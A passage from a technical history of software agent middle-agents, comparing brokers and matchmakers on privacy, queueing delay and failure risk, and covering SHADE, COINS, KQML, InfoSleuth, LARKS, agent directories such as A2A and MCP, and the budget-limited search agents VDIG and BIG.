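With a broker, the portfolio agent sends the whole query to the broker, which chooses a provider, forwards the query and passes back the price. The broker therefore learns which agent requested the IBM price, which provider supplied it and what the price was. If the service charges a fee, the broker also needs the payment details. The provider deals only with the broker and need not learn that the portfolio agent exists. The portfolio agent receives the price but may never learn which provider supplied it.

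Klusch and Sycara note that a matchmaker's client can choose after seeing the list, whereas a broker's client has to state any conditions in the request. If the portfolio agent would refuse prices that are fifteen minutes old, it must specify this in its request to the broker.

With a blackboard, the portfolio agent posts a request for the price of IBM, and any provider that reads the request and has the price can reply. The request reveals the agent's interest in IBM to the blackboard and to every provider that reads it, including those without the price. The providers reveal little about themselves until they reply. If none replies, the agent can't determine whether no provider has the price or the right one hasn't read the request yet.

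Brokers also handle far more messages than matchmakers. A first request takes four messages with either, but a requester that keeps the matchmaker's list needs only two messages for each later request. Fifty requests to the same provider therefore take 102 messages with a matchmaker, which handles two of them, and 200 with a broker, which handles them all.

### How long the requester waits

A requester cares about how quickly the answer comes, which depends mainly on how busy the providers are. A standard formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average response time, *r*:

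r = D / (1 − D/(PN))

*D* is the average time a provider takes to serve one request, *P* is the average time between new requests in the whole system, and *N* is the number of providers. If the requesters divide their requests evenly, each provider receives one every *PN* seconds on average and spends *D* seconds on it. The provider is busy for a fraction D/(PN) of the time and free for the rest, 1 − D/(PN), which is the formula's denominator. A provider that is free half the time takes, on average, twice as long to answer as one that never has a queue. The formula assumes that arrivals and service times vary at random.

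Suppose each request takes 15 seconds to serve and a new one arrives every 10 seconds. With three providers, r = 15 ÷ (1 − 15/30) = 30 seconds. With two providers, r = 15 ÷ (1 − 15/20) = 60 seconds. A single provider would receive 15 seconds of work every 10 seconds, so its queue would grow for as long as requests kept coming. The formula doesn't apply in that case because there is no steady state.

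| Providers | Share of time each is busy | Response time, separate queues | Response time, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 30 s | about 17 s |
| 2 | 75% | 60 s | about 34 s |
| 1 | overloaded | no steady state | no steady state |

The last column, calculated from the same numbers with the standard formula for a shared queue, shows the potential advantage of a broker. When requesters choose providers at random, one provider may have three requests waiting while another is idle. A broker can hold the requests in a single queue and give the next one to the first provider that becomes free. Requesters who use a matchmaker could do something similar if providers kept updating their advertisements with their current load, but this would take many more messages.

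Neither formula includes the middle-agent's own processing time. A broker that takes a tenth of a second to process each request can handle at most ten requests a second, regardless of how many providers it has.

### When providers fail and return

Decker and colleagues report that systems with a broker cope more quickly than systems with a matchmaker when the available providers keep changing. The numbers above help explain why. If only one provider runs for five minutes, it can serve 20 of the 30 requests that arrive. About ten are left waiting, and the newest will wait roughly two and a half minutes before the provider starts on it.

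Suppose a second provider comes back. A broker holding the ten waiting requests can start giving them to that provider at once. Together, the two providers serve eight requests a minute while six new ones arrive, so they clear the backlog in about five minutes.

With a matchmaker, the ten requests are already in the queue of the provider that stayed up. Their requesters have no reason to go back to the matchmaker, because in WARREN an agent did so only when its provider failed, and this provider is slow but still working. The restored provider can therefore take only new requests. If it takes half of them, the old provider receives three a minute and serves four, so it needs about ten minutes to clear its queue. With all three providers running again, the backlog clears in less than two minutes with the broker and five with the matchmaker.

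A requester could improve on this by setting a time limit, withdrawing its request when the limit passes and asking the matchmaker for a new list. It would then have to guess how long to wait, and if many requesters withdrew at the same moment, they might all switch to the restored provider. The broker has an advantage here because, unlike any single requester, it can see the whole queue.

These calculations assume that all the providers are identical and cooperative. Identical providers suit a broker, because it can give a request to any of them without making the answer worse. If one stock service is faster and another more accurate, the requester may prefer to choose from a matchmaker's list. Cooperative providers describe themselves truthfully and do the work they promise. The calculations are therefore of little use for predicting what happens in a market where providers exaggerate,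 or where a dishonest broker sends business to whoever pays it most.

### When the middle-agent fails

Brokers and matchmakers also differ in what happens when they themselves break down. Suppose each provider is out of action with probability *f* and the middle-agent with probability *m*, and that these failures are independent. A request fails if the middle-agent is down or if all *N* providers are down. The system's vulnerability, *V*, is the probability of this:

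V = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − fᴺ)

When both risks are small, this is roughly m + fᴺ. If three stock-price agents are each as reliable as the one for Security APL, and its figure of 0.89 means that it fails 11% of the time, the chance that all three are down is 0.11³, or about 0.13%. If the middle-agent is down 1% of the time, the total risk is about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the middle-agent, so adding a fourth provider would hardly help.

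A requester that uses a matchmaker can avoid most of this risk by keeping a copy of the advertisements it has received. If the matchmaker fails, the requester takes the next name from its own list. Its vulnerability no longer includes *m* and falls to fᴺ, or 0.13%. An agent that has just joined has no list and still depends on the matchmaker for its first request.

The copied list gradually goes out of date. A WARREN agent withdrew its advertisement from the matchmaker when it shut down, but lists that requesters had already copied would still include it. Requesters would also miss new providers that were cheaper or more reliable. Decker and colleagues suggested that requesters could subscribe to updates from the matchmaker on the services that matter most to them.

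Caching doesn't help when a broker fails. The requester doesn't know who the providers are, and every request and reply goes through the broker, which makes it a single point of failure. A crash can also disrupt work in progress. In Klusch and Sycara's formal description, a broker keeps a record of the requests still waiting for results and who sent each one. If that record is lost, a provider may finish its work and return a result that the broker cannot deliver.

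The obvious remedy is to have more than one broker. Kumar, Cohen and Levesque designed the Adaptive Agent Architecture, in which brokers form a team and jointly commit to serving every agent that registers with it. If one broker fails, another takes its place. Earlier theory assumed that a team's members never changed, and Kumar and Cohen extended it so that brokers could join and leave. If two brokers are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But the brokers must keep each other informed about which agents have registered, and extra brokers don't protect against faults that affect all of them, such as a broken network link.

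### Using both at once

An open system with brokers usually also needs a matchmaker so that requesters can find the brokers. In a hybrid design, both brokers and providers advertise to the matchmaker. A requester looks up a broker there and normally works through it, so it benefits from the shared queue. If the broker fails, the requester returns to the matchmaker to find another broker or the providers themselves.

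The hybrid offers less privacy than a broker. Requesters can fall back on the providers only if the matchmaker publishes what the providers can do, so the broker is no longer the only agent that knows their capabilities. A requester that contacts a provider directly also reveals who it is and what it wants. This may not matter to someone checking the price of IBM shares, but an investor quietly preparing a large purchase might prefer to wait until the broker is working again.

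Decker and colleagues had earlier described a stricter combination, which they compared to a department in a human bureaucracy. A manager agent finds several stock-price agents through the matchmaker and recruits them. The stock-price agents then withdraw their own advertisements, so requesters can reach them only through the manager. The manager can balance the work among them and answer questions that need more than one source. If it fails, requesters lose access to all of the stock-price agents, even though those agents are still running.

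The best arrangement depends on the purpose. A matchmaker suits requesters who want to compare providers and can keep a list of them for later. A broker is better when demand is heavy, when providers come and go, or when requesters and providers should not deal with each other directly.

### SHADE and COINS

Kuokka and Harada (1996), in *Integrating Information via Matchmaking*, describe two matchmakers already in use at Lockheed, the American aerospace company, and the projects that adopted them. Their main complaint about existing search tools was that the tools treated information providers as passive. Consumers had to do all the searching, even though many providers were eager to be found, and providers could not tell earlier customers that their information had changed.

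SHADE, the first of the two, worked with requests and advertisements written in formal logic. It combined several of the roles in the table of nine. A requester could ask SHADE to recommend a provider and then contact the provider itself, or ask SHADE to act as a broker and carry messages in both directions. SHADE could also "recruit" a provider by passing on the request and having the provider reply directly to the requester. Recruiting spares the middle-agent from carrying large replies, though the provider then learns who asked. This range of services may explain why Klusch and Sycara list SHADE as a broker, although its builders called it a matchmaker.

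The first users were engineers. A large satellite project may employ hundreds of them, and a change one engineer makes can affect people that engineer has never met. In one example, a designer alters a gimbal, a pivoting mount, and its mass comes to 5.5 kg, but the specialist who divides up the satellite's total mass has allowed less than 5 kg for it. Each engineer has a program that registers with SHADE the quantities that engineer cares about. SHADE connects the two programs, they exchange figures, and both engineers see the conflict.

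SHADE could also forward problem reports. A systems engineer asked to hear about any new problem, and when a designer posted one, SHADE sent it on. Kuokka and Harada say that a problem that might have gone unnoticed for many weeks reached the people concerned within minutes. They were comparing SHADE with their own account of how large projects normally work, through weekly meetings and layers of management, and did not time a similar team without SHADE.

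Another project used SHADE in a web prototype for selling satellite photographs. In the published example, the Landsat database advertises detailed images taken between 1986 and 1989. A customer requests images of a region taken since the start of 1985, and SHADE sends the request to the databases that may have some. Landsat returns two, from 1988 and 1989. If no database fits, SHADE returns a reason, so the customer can relax one of her conditions and try again. She also doesn't have to try every database, which saves money where databases charge for each query.

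COINS, the second matchmaker, worked with ordinary text, since nobody could expect people to write web pages in formal logic. It reduced each document to a list of word stems, with a count for each, and compared the lists, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Suppose a project summary contains "control" 9 times and "gimbal" 5 times, while the whole collection contains them 900 times and 20 times. Dividing each word's count in the summary by its count in the collection gives 0.01 for "control" and 0.25 for "gimbal", so a document about gimbals is a much better match than one about control. COINS revised its counts as more documents arrived.

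A user could give COINS a description of her own project and ask to hear about anything similar. In a trial with two satellite projects, COINS returned the names of two related documents, their owner's email address and match scores of 0.68 and 0.48. COINS didn't store the documents, so the user had to get them from the owner. The F-22 fighter project used COINS to help engineers find design documents and specifications without knowing where they were.

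Kuokka and Harada acknowledged a privacy problem: a customer who asks for a list of car dealers might then receive sales offers from all of them. To address this, some of SHADE's services could keep either side anonymous. But SHADE also let other agents subscribe to its own traffic, and one of them used this to display every advertisement and request in the system. This is useful to engineers testing a network of agents, but on the open internet it would let whoever ran it see what everyone was looking for.

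They found matchmaking most useful for locating services that came and went, and for telling people about changes. They had only partly demonstrated a third benefit they hoped for, letting providers find customers. They also reported that SHADE and COINS gave little support for recovering from errors or checking whether a request was still in progress, and that nobody had worked out how to keep a network of agents consistent with its matchmaker. Growing systems would need to divide the matchmaker's work among several machines. Decker and Sycara's group later developed protocols for this, according to Sycara, Klusch and colleagues in *Matchmaking among Heterogeneous Agents on the Internet*.

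Kuokka and Harada expected their matchmakers to miss some suitable providers and suggest some wrong ones, but they did not report how often either happened. A database cannot advertise every fact it holds, so it has to summarize. If the summary is too broad, the matchmaker sends the database requests it cannot answer, and if it is too narrow, the matchmaker fails to send requests the database could have answered. SHADE's language was adequate for simple properties such as the date and resolution of a photograph, but describing a whole body of knowledge proved much harder than writing a query. SHADE also compared only the terms it received, so a provider that advertised engines would miss a customer who asked for a propulsion system.

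## How agents describe what they can do

Before one agent can use another, they must share a message format, a language for the content of the message, and a set of terms that mean the same thing to both. In the early 1990s, separate working groups in the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a consortium supported by the US defense research agency ARPA, worked on these problems. One group designed KIF, a logical language for content, and another designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) for messages. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) set out a first draft of KQML.

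### KQML

A KQML message has two layers. The outer layer gives the kind of act, called a performative, which may be a question, an assertion, a command or an offer. The inner layer is the content, in any language that the two agents share. One example in Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, asks for the price of IBM shares. With a sender and a label for the reply added, it looks like this:

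```
(ask-one
  :sender      portfolio-agent
  :receiver    stock-server
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    LPROLOG
  :ontology    NYSE-TICKS
  :content     (PRICE IBM ?price))
```

The portfolio agent uses "ask-one" to request a single answer, and "?price" marks the blank to fill. The stock server replies with a "tell" message labeled q1, with a number in the blank. If the portfolio agent wraps its question in "subscribe", the server sends a new message whenever the price changes.

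Because the layers are separate, software can deliver a message without interpreting its content. Each agent in Finin's group had its own router, a copy of one standard program, which used only the outer layer. This allowed connections between programs that were not designed to work together. In one experiment on military transport, KQML linked a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a tool that reasoned from past cases. The uses Finin and colleagues report were prototypes and demonstrations.

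KQML calls a middle-agent a facilitator. A provider sends it an "advertise" message, which contains a pattern for the messages that the provider will accept. Labrou and Finin (1997), in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, specify that the provider's commitment to accept matching messages extends to every agent that the facilitator knows. A requester can then ask for any of the three kinds of help that SHADE offered. Suppose the stock server has advertised, and the portfolio agent sends the facilitator its question about IBM inside one of these messages:

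| Message to the facilitator | What the facilitator does | Where the stock server sends the price | Messages in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommend-one | Sends the portfolio agent a copy of the advertisement, so that it can ask the stock server itself | To the portfolio agent | 4 |
| recruit-one | Forwards the question in the portfolio agent's name | To the portfolio agent | 3 |
| broker-one | Asks the question in its own name | To the facilitator, which passes the price on without the stock server's name | 4 |

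An advertisement commits a provider to less than it seems to. The provider may answer any message with "sorry", meaning it understood the request but has nothing to offer, and it need not give a reason. KQML also doesn't specify how a facilitator should decide whether an advertisement fits a request when their wording differs.

### Matching in InfoSleuth

InfoSleuth had detailed rules for this decision. MCC, a research organization in Texas, developed the system in the 1990s and called its middle-agents brokers, but they returned a list of providers and so were matchmakers. In *Scalable Semantic Brokering over Dynamic Heterogeneous Data Sources in InfoSleuth*, Nodine, Ngu and colleagues (2001) explain why matching the form of a request is not enough. Two agents may both accept queries in SQL, the standard database language, even though one holds medical records and the other holds data on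 aircraft parts.

An InfoSleuth advertisement draws on separate small ontologies for the kinds of message the agent accepts, its query language, the service it performs and the subject of its data. The agent can limit any of these, for example by restricting its data to patients of certain ages. The matchmaker matches an advertisement to a query if the advertisement includes every ontology the query uses and the limits in the two are compatible.

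In the paper's main example, a database agent, ResourceAgent5, has advertised that it holds medical records, and another agent needs records of patients aged 25 to 65 with diagnosis code 40w.

| | Advertisement | Query | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query language | SQL | SQL | Yes |
| Where the agent computes the answer | On its own data | On its own data | Yes |
| Patient's age | 43 to 75 | 25 to 65 | Yes, from 43 to 65 |
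| Diagnosis code | No limit given | 40w | Yes |

Two ranges overlap if the higher minimum is no greater than the lower maximum. Here the higher minimum is 43 and the lower maximum is 65, so the matchmaker returns ResourceAgent5. If the query had asked for patients aged 20 to 40, the lower maximum would have been 40, which is less than 43, and the matchmaker would have left the agent out.

A match means only that the agent may have something relevant. ResourceAgent5 has no data on patients aged 25 to 42, and it may have no patient between 43 and 65 with that diagnosis. Klusch and Sycara reproduce a similar case where an agent that advertises contaminated sites in Texas matches a query about Austin, whether or not any of its sites are there. The loose rule makes sense for collecting data, because the requester can query several partial sources and combine their answers. This wastes some queries,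 but a stricter rule would exclude sources that hold part of the answer.

Subjects can also match through a hierarchy. A query about vehicles would match an agent that advertises trucks, since every truck is a vehicle. An agent that advertises only vehicles would not match a query about trucks, because its data might not answer it.

### Several matchmakers at once

The InfoSleuth team found that a single matchmaker worked well for a few dozen agents. For larger systems, they let matchmakers advertise to one another as equals. A matchmaker that receives a query searches its own advertisements and can forward the query to the others it has on record, which may forward it again. If the request is for only one provider, the search goes from one matchmaker to the next until it finds a match. If the request is for all matching providers, the matchmakers search in parallel, and the first matchmaker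 merges the lists and removes duplicates. A limit on the number of forwarding steps and a check for loops keep a query from circulating indefinitely.

Each provider advertises to a set number of matchmakers and periodically asks them whether they still have its entry. If a matchmaker has failed or lost the entry, the provider advertises to another.

Nodine and colleagues measured response times on the working system, from the user's query to the result on the screen. With 4 to 8 database agents, several matchmakers took between 85% and 112% of the time that a single one took. With 16 database agents, they took between 30% and 76%. The extra computers may account for much of this gain, because each of the several matchmakers had its own workstation, while the single matchmaker shared one with all the other agents. When the team made the matchmakers specialize, by keeping all the agents for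 each type of query at one matchmaker, response times fell to between 29% and 87% of those without specialization.

Because running hundreds of real agents was impractical, the team simulated them. Each advertisement took one second to check, so a single matchmaker with 24 advertisements needed 24 seconds per query and could not keep up with a query every 10 seconds. Twenty matchmakers could keep up, and they answered faster when they divided the advertisements among themselves than when each held a full copy, because they could search their shares in parallel. In another simulation, the team increased the number of databases from 12 to 240 and added one matchmaker for every 12 databases. Response times rose at first and then tended to level off.

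The team also simulated failures in a system of five matchmakers and 20 databases. Only one database could answer each query. The second column below shows the average result for providers that advertised to one to five matchmakers.

| Average time before a matchmaker failed | Queries that received any reply | Right provider found, of those: one advertisement | Two advertisements | Five advertisements |
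|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 69% | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 76% | 85% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 24% | 20% | 76% | 100% |

The last column looks better than the service a requester would have received. With failures every 15 minutes and advertisements at all five matchmakers, only 17% of queries received a reply and so succeeded. Extra advertisements keep a provider's entry available, but they don't help a requester whose chosen matchmaker is down, because the requester still has to notice the failure and try another. That switch would be slow in the simulation, where agents waited up to five minutes for a reply.

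### LARKS and degrees of matching

InfoSleuth's ranges suit databases, but many agents perform a task instead of holding records. *Larks* (Sycara, Widoff and colleagues, 2002) presents a language for describing both kinds of agent, the Language for Advertisement and Request for Knowledge Sharing (LARKS). A description gives the general context, the inputs and outputs with their data types, and the conditions they must satisfy. It can also define its terms and include an explanation in ordinary English. Advertisements and requests have the same form, and the KQML message containing the description shows which one it is.

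The matchmaker has five filters, and its user can choose which to apply:

1. The context filter removes advertisements from unrelated fields.
2. The profile filter compares the words of the two descriptions, as COINS did.
3. The similarity filter compares individual parts of the descriptions and uses any definitions attached to the words.
4. The signature filter checks whether the types of input and output fit.
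5. The constraint filter checks whether the advertised conditions logically satisfy the requested ones.

The first three filters find descriptions that resemble each other, and the last two test whether the provider could do the job. In the paper's examples, one agent sorts lists of up to 100 whole numbers, and another sorts lists of real numbers or text, of any length. A requester who needs 50 whole numbers sorted can use the second agent, although its description differs from the request, because it accepts every list the requester would send. The first agent could not help a requester with 5,000 names. Comparing words would give both pairs of descriptions much the same score, because resemblance is symmetric. Only the stricter last two filters can show that the general agent can replace the specialized one but not the reverse.

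The strict filters take more computation, so a matchmaker can use the loose ones first to shorten the list. A user who only wants to browse can use the loose filters alone.

LARKS also reduces how much vocabulary the agents must share beforehand. In one example, a requester asks about air missions, and a provider advertises missions flown by radar aircraft. Each attaches a definition to its term. By comparing the definitions, the matchmaker can work out that the provider's missions are a kind of air mission, even if neither agent has encountered the other's term. The definitions must still ultimately rely on basic words that all the agents use in the same way.

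### What a shared vocabulary costs

That last requirement was the hardest to meet. The best record of the work involved comes from the Environmental Data Exchange Network (EDEN), which used InfoSleuth to combine government data on hazardous waste. *Agent-Based Semantic Interoperability in InfoSleuth*, by Fowler, Nodine and colleagues, lists nine databases from three US agencies and the European Environment Agency. Linking nine databases through a shared vocabulary, or ontology, takes nine mappings, while translating between every pair would take 36.

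Each mapping could still be difficult. *InfoSleuth* (Pitts and Fowler, 2001) describes the plan for the pilot, in which the team had to build the ontology, partly from a European environmental thesaurus, then map every database to it, and then reconcile the different ways the databases recorded the same value. Mercury might appear under that name, as "quicksilver", or as the registry number 7439-97-6, with or without the dashes. A program can convert these forms with a table.

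Other differences had no exact conversion. Some databases recorded the amount of a chemical, its depth, and the date and method of measurement. Others gave one figure for a whole site or noted only that the chemical was present. One database might list individual chemicals while another listed groups of waste. Fowler and colleagues expected exact mappings to be fairly rare, because an ontology general enough to accommodate new databases will seldom fit any of them perfectly. The concepts themselves could also be incomplete or still changing. As a partial remedy, the team tagged every result with its source so that users could judge how far to trust it.

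Small inconsistencies can make formal matching fail. The published listings for ResourceAgent5 call one ontology "service" in the advertisement and "services" in the query. This is probably a misprint, but the two would not match as printed because InfoSleuth requires identical names. The LARKS paper defines "LowPrice" as at least $1,800 in a sample advertisement and as at most $1,800 in an ontology offered for use with it. Perhaps in the advertisement it means the bottom of a price range. A program that compared only the names would miss this conflict, which a person would notice at once.

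### Unverified and outdated entries

An advertisement is the provider's own account of itself, and it may be wrong even if it is well worded. ResourceAgent5 could list the wrong age range by mistake, and InfoSleuth's matching rules would not detect the error, because they compare descriptions and never examine the data. A provider could also make false claims deliberately. Klusch and Sycara list the verification of claimed capabilities among the things that clients need from a middle-agent. *agent Consumer Reports* proposes that a broker compile reports on agents and add them to LARKS descriptions. It assumes that all the agents share one ontology, so it does not resolve the earlier difficulty.

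Accurate entries also go out of date. InfoSleuth's matchmakers periodically sent each provider a short message, called a "ping", to check that it was running, and deleted any provider that missed several. If a matchmaker did this every ten minutes and allowed three misses, a provider that had stopped running could stay on the list for about half an hour. A ping showed only that a provider was running, so a provider whose data changed had to send a new advertisement to every matchmaker that held the old one.

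### Why these networks stayed small

InfoSleuth worked in EDEN and in a project that tracked new technology, but neither it nor KQML became a general way for websites to describe their services. The effort of joining and the small early benefit probably explain much of this. A provider had to write an advertisement, map its data to an ontology and keep both up to date. Providers and requesters each gained little until many of the other group used the same ontology.

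In EDEN, Congress broke this deadlock by requiring the agencies to share more of their data on environmental clean-up. Online shops had no such obligation, and they could reach customers through ordinary web pages, which search engines would index without requiring the shops to adopt anything. Some shops also had reason to avoid precise descriptions, since these make prices easier to compare, and some music shops had blocked BargainFinder.

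KQML standardized the message wrapper but left the content open, so it could spread without solving this problem. Finin and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers thought it too early to agree on a single content language, and they expected many shared ontologies instead of one. Two agents could therefore exchange correct KQML messages and still not understand each other. Groups could also add their own performatives, which suited each project but made it harder to connect agents from different projects.

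An agent first had to find a middle-agent, which was a smaller version of the connection problem. A KQML agent usually looked for a facilitator at a standard address on its local network, and an InfoSleuth agent started with a supplied list of matchmakers. Finin and colleagues recognized that a national system would need something like the internet's directory of names, but organized by subject. Klusch and Sycara noted that connecting separate agent systems was crucial on an open network but had still received little attention. These explanations come from people who built the systems. They fit the outcome, but none comes from the website owners who never joined.

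### Agent directories since 2025

Language models make joining easier because they can compare descriptions written in ordinary prose. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, uses this ability. A provider publishes an "agent card", a small file that gives the agent's name, its web address, the formats it accepts and how to log in. The card also lists the agent's skills, each described in the provider's own words, sometimes with sample requests. As in KQML, the standard fixes the outer structure and leaves the parties to define most of the meaning.

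Providers usually put an agent card at a standard address on their website, where any requester that knows the site can find it. A requester that doesn't know the site needs a directory, and the 2025 specification did not define a standard way to search directories.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects language models to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Its public registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Each entry gives a server's name, version and description, and where to download or contact it. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain that matches the server's name. This stops a stranger from listing a server under a company's name, but it doesn't test whether the server does what its description claims. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the software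 and to other directories that reuse its entries. An A2A card can carry a digital signature, which shows who issued the card but doesn't show how well the agent works.

Prose descriptions are easier to write than InfoSleuth advertisements, but a matchmaker can infer less from them. InfoSleuth could tell from ResourceAgent5's advertised age range of 43 to 75 that the agent had no records of patients under 43. If the agent had instead described its records as "mostly older patients", a language model would probably match them to a query about people aged 25 to 65, but it could not rule out records of patients under 43.

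## Searching within a budget, alone and in teams

An agent that has found several suitable sources still has to decide how many of them to consult. Every query takes time, and some cost money. Kahle left the problem of budgets open in his 1989 draft, and the Softbot used its estimate of a search's size only to decide whether to ask its user for more detail. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst built agents that weighed the time and money a query would take against its benefit. Such an agent may stop before its search is complete, because the remaining sources are unlikely to improve the decision the search is meant to inform enough to justify more queries.

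### When another query is worth making

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two products. Product A is worth 60 to her. Product B is worth either 40 or 90, with equal chance. If she chooses B without finding out which, its expected value to her is (40 + 90) ÷ 2 = 65, slightly more than A's 60.

Now suppose a review would tell her which value is right. Half the time she would learn that B is worth 90 and buy it. The other half, she would learn that B is worth 40 and buy A instead, for 60. Her expected result rises to (90 + 60) ÷ 2 = 75. The review is therefore worth up to 10 to her, including both the fee and the trouble of waiting for it. In general:

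value of a query = expected result with the answer − expected result of the best choice without it

A query is worth nothing if no answer could change the decision. For example, if B were worth either 65 or 90, the buyer would prefer B to A regardless of the review.

Less reliable reviews are worth less. If the review is right 80% of the time, a favourable one raises B's expected value to 80. An unfavourable one lowers it to 50, so she buys A instead. Her expected result is (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70, and the review is worth 5. A review that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even an unfavourable one leaves B's expected value at 60, the same as A's.

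Some sources also fail to answer. Suppose several sites hold the fully reliable review, each answers half the time, and each charges 2 per query. Asking one site is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Asking a second at the same time raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%, which adds 2.5 and costs 2, so it is barely worthwhile. A third would add only 1.25 and cost 2, so the buyer should stop at two.

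Grass and Zilberstein (1997), in *Planning Information Gathering Under Uncertainty*, built this kind of calculation into a planner called VDIG, for Value-Driven Information Gathering. VDIG has a model of the user's decision, which links facts about a product to how well it would suit her. It also has a database that gives each source's fee and the probability that it will reply after one unit of time, two units, and so on. From these, the planner predicts how well off the user would be if it stopped and decided at time *t*:

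U(*t*) = Σ P(*S*, *t*) × V(*S*) − C(*t*) − M

*S* is a set of facts, P(*S*, *t*) is the probability that exactly those facts will have arrived by time *t*, and V(*S*) is the value of knowing them. Σ adds up the results for every possible set. C(*t*) is the loss from waiting until time *t*, and M is the total fees. A new query is worth however much it would raise the maximum of U. The planner sends the most valuable queries first and stops gathering information when waiting longer would only lower U.

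The planner has to value facts in sets because a set can be worth less than the sum of its parts. In a test model for deciding whether to buy a piece of software, the result of a demonstration was worth 0.788 alone and the processor requirement 0.466. Together they were worth 0.884, less than their sum of 1.254, because each made the other less necessary. The number of possible sets doubles with every added fact, so VDIG concentrated on the four facts that looked most valuable.

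In one run, VDIG first sent queries about the demonstration and the processor. At step 3 it sent a query about the program's features, and at step 4 it sent the same query to another source. A review arrived at step 12 and made the remaining queries less useful, and VDIG stopped at step 15.

Grass and Zilberstein compared VDIG with three other strategies on simulated sources.

| Strategy | Utility | Correct decisions |
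|---|---|---|
| Always buy, without gathering anything | 1.120 | 60% |
| Try to cover every relevant fact | 2.090 | 62% |
| VDIG | 3.055 | 76% |
| Perfect information at no cost | 4.040 | 100% |

VDIG gained about two thirds of the utility that perfect information would have added, and the coverage strategy gained about one third. Grass and Zilberstein attribute the difference largely to sources that answered late or not at all. VDIG coped with these better because it could ask several sources for an important fact and ignore unimportant facts. The simulation also helped VDIG, because any answer that arrived was true and the planner already knew how likely each source was to respond. An agent on the web would have to estimate how likely each source was to respond and how likely its answer was to be true.

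### The parts of BIG

Lesser, Horling and colleagues (2000), in *BIG*, describe a larger agent from the same department, which recommended software to buy. Its name stands for resource-Bounded Information Gathering. The user states what kind of program she wants, what she will pay for it, and how much time and money the search may take. BIG then does the work in stages:

1. The task assessor lays out the possible ways to carry out the search.
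2. The scheduler chooses among them and puts the chosen steps in order.
3. The planner, called RESUN, carries out the steps and keeps track of what is still uncertain about each product.
4. Text extractors find prices, system requirements and opinions in web pages. Some are fast and look for a few keywords, while others analyse whole sentences.
5. The decision maker scores the products and recommends one.

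The task assessor describes the options in TÆMS (Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation), a language that represents a job as a tree, with the whole job at the top and the actions the agent can perform at the bottom. Each action's quality, cost and duration are uncertain, so the estimate for each is a list of possible values with their probabilities. Quality is an abstract number for how much the action contributes to the result.

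*Sophisticated Information Gathering in a Marketplace of Information Providers*, by Lesser, Horling and colleagues, uses a small example of a search for a personal computer. The agent first gets basic information from one or both of two shops, then gathers reviews from one or both of two review sites. It has three options at each stage, so there are nine ways to do the job. The tree also records that the first stage "enables" the second, because the agent cannot look up reviews before it knows the names of the computers.

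The scheduler picks different actions for different users:

| What the user wants | Expected quality | Cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best result, with no limits | 55.3 | $2 | 11.5 min |
| An even balance of quality, cost and time | 22.4 | $0 | 5.6 min |
| The best result within 7 minutes | 25.9 | $2 | 6.1 min |

For the user with seven minutes, the scheduler chose the shop PC Mall over PC Connection, although PC Connection was expected to provide better information. PC Connection was more likely to fail, and a failure would have left the agent without the product names it needed to use the review site. The chosen schedule still had a 9% chance of taking eight minutes.

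A tree with *n* actions can yield up to 2ⁿ combinations. BIG's trees typically had 25 to 30 actions, which could yield as many as 33 million to a billion combinations. The scheduler discarded unpromising combinations early and took about 10 seconds, but it might not find the best schedule.

Unlike VDIG, BIG counts reading against its budget, since a thorough extractor may take longer than the download. It also plans the whole search in advance instead of choosing a query or two at a time. VDIG derives the value of a fact from the user's decision, while the quality figures in TÆMS start as estimates by programmers or by the program that builds the tree. A wrong estimate can therefore make BIG use its budget badly even if the scheduler works perfectly.

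### Ten minutes to find a word processor

Lesser and colleagues follow one search in detail. A student wants a Macintosh word processor for no more than $200, and weights price at 60% and quality at 40%. The search may cost up to $5 and should take about ten minutes, though the scheduler may exceed that a little if the result is better.

BIG queries three online shops, MacZone, Cyberian Outpost and MacMall, in parallel. They return short descriptions of 56, 78 and 86 documents. BIG has time to process only a few of these 220 documents, so it picks 13 by their keywords and by how useful each site has been before. A classifier, trained on examples of pages that do and don't describe word processors, rejects 4 of the 13. Two of these describe translation programs, one describes a program that reads scanned text, and one describes a speech recognition program. BIG finds a product in each of the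 other 9. It then retrieves 6 more documents, rejects 1 and finds 5 more products, for a total of 14. Removing upgrades and programs that don't run on a Macintosh leaves 6.

One of these is Corel WordPerfect 3.5. A quick extractor finds its name, that it costs $159.95 and that it needs 6 MB of disk space. A second extractor finds that it runs on a Macintosh and confirms the name and price, so BIG raises its accuracy ratings for both. BIG then looks for reviews through the search engines Yahoo and Infoseek. It treats four pages as reviews of WordPerfect, although one is only a list of Corel's products. It also gets reviews from Benchin, a site that specializes in them.

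When reviews disagree, BIG adjusts each rating according to the quality of the site that published it. In a separate example, a medium-quality site gives a product 4 out of 5, and a better site gives it 3. BIG has a table for each class of site that converts a published rating into a range of likely true ratings, and it averages the two ranges. The result is 2.85, lower than either review, because the table for medium-quality sites heavily discounts a rating of 4. This discount reflects the judgment of the researchers, who wrote the tables by hand from their experience with the system.

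In the end, BIG recommends WordPerfect. Its confidence is not very high, because another program, Nisus Writer 5.1, scored almost as well.

The student asked for 600 seconds, the scheduler planned 622 and the search took 629. The total was close to the plan partly because some of the errors cancelled out. One step took 10 seconds instead of 34, for example, and another took 58 instead of 35. The $5 limit had no effect, since all the sources were free.

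### What more time and money bought

BIG repeated the word-processor search ten times at each of three time limits. The table gives the averages.

| Time requested | Time used | Documents | Products found | Products compared | Confidence in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 310 s | 12 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 600 s | 746 s | 45 | 20 | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| 900 s | 985 s | 61 | 31 | 7.8 | 0.95 |

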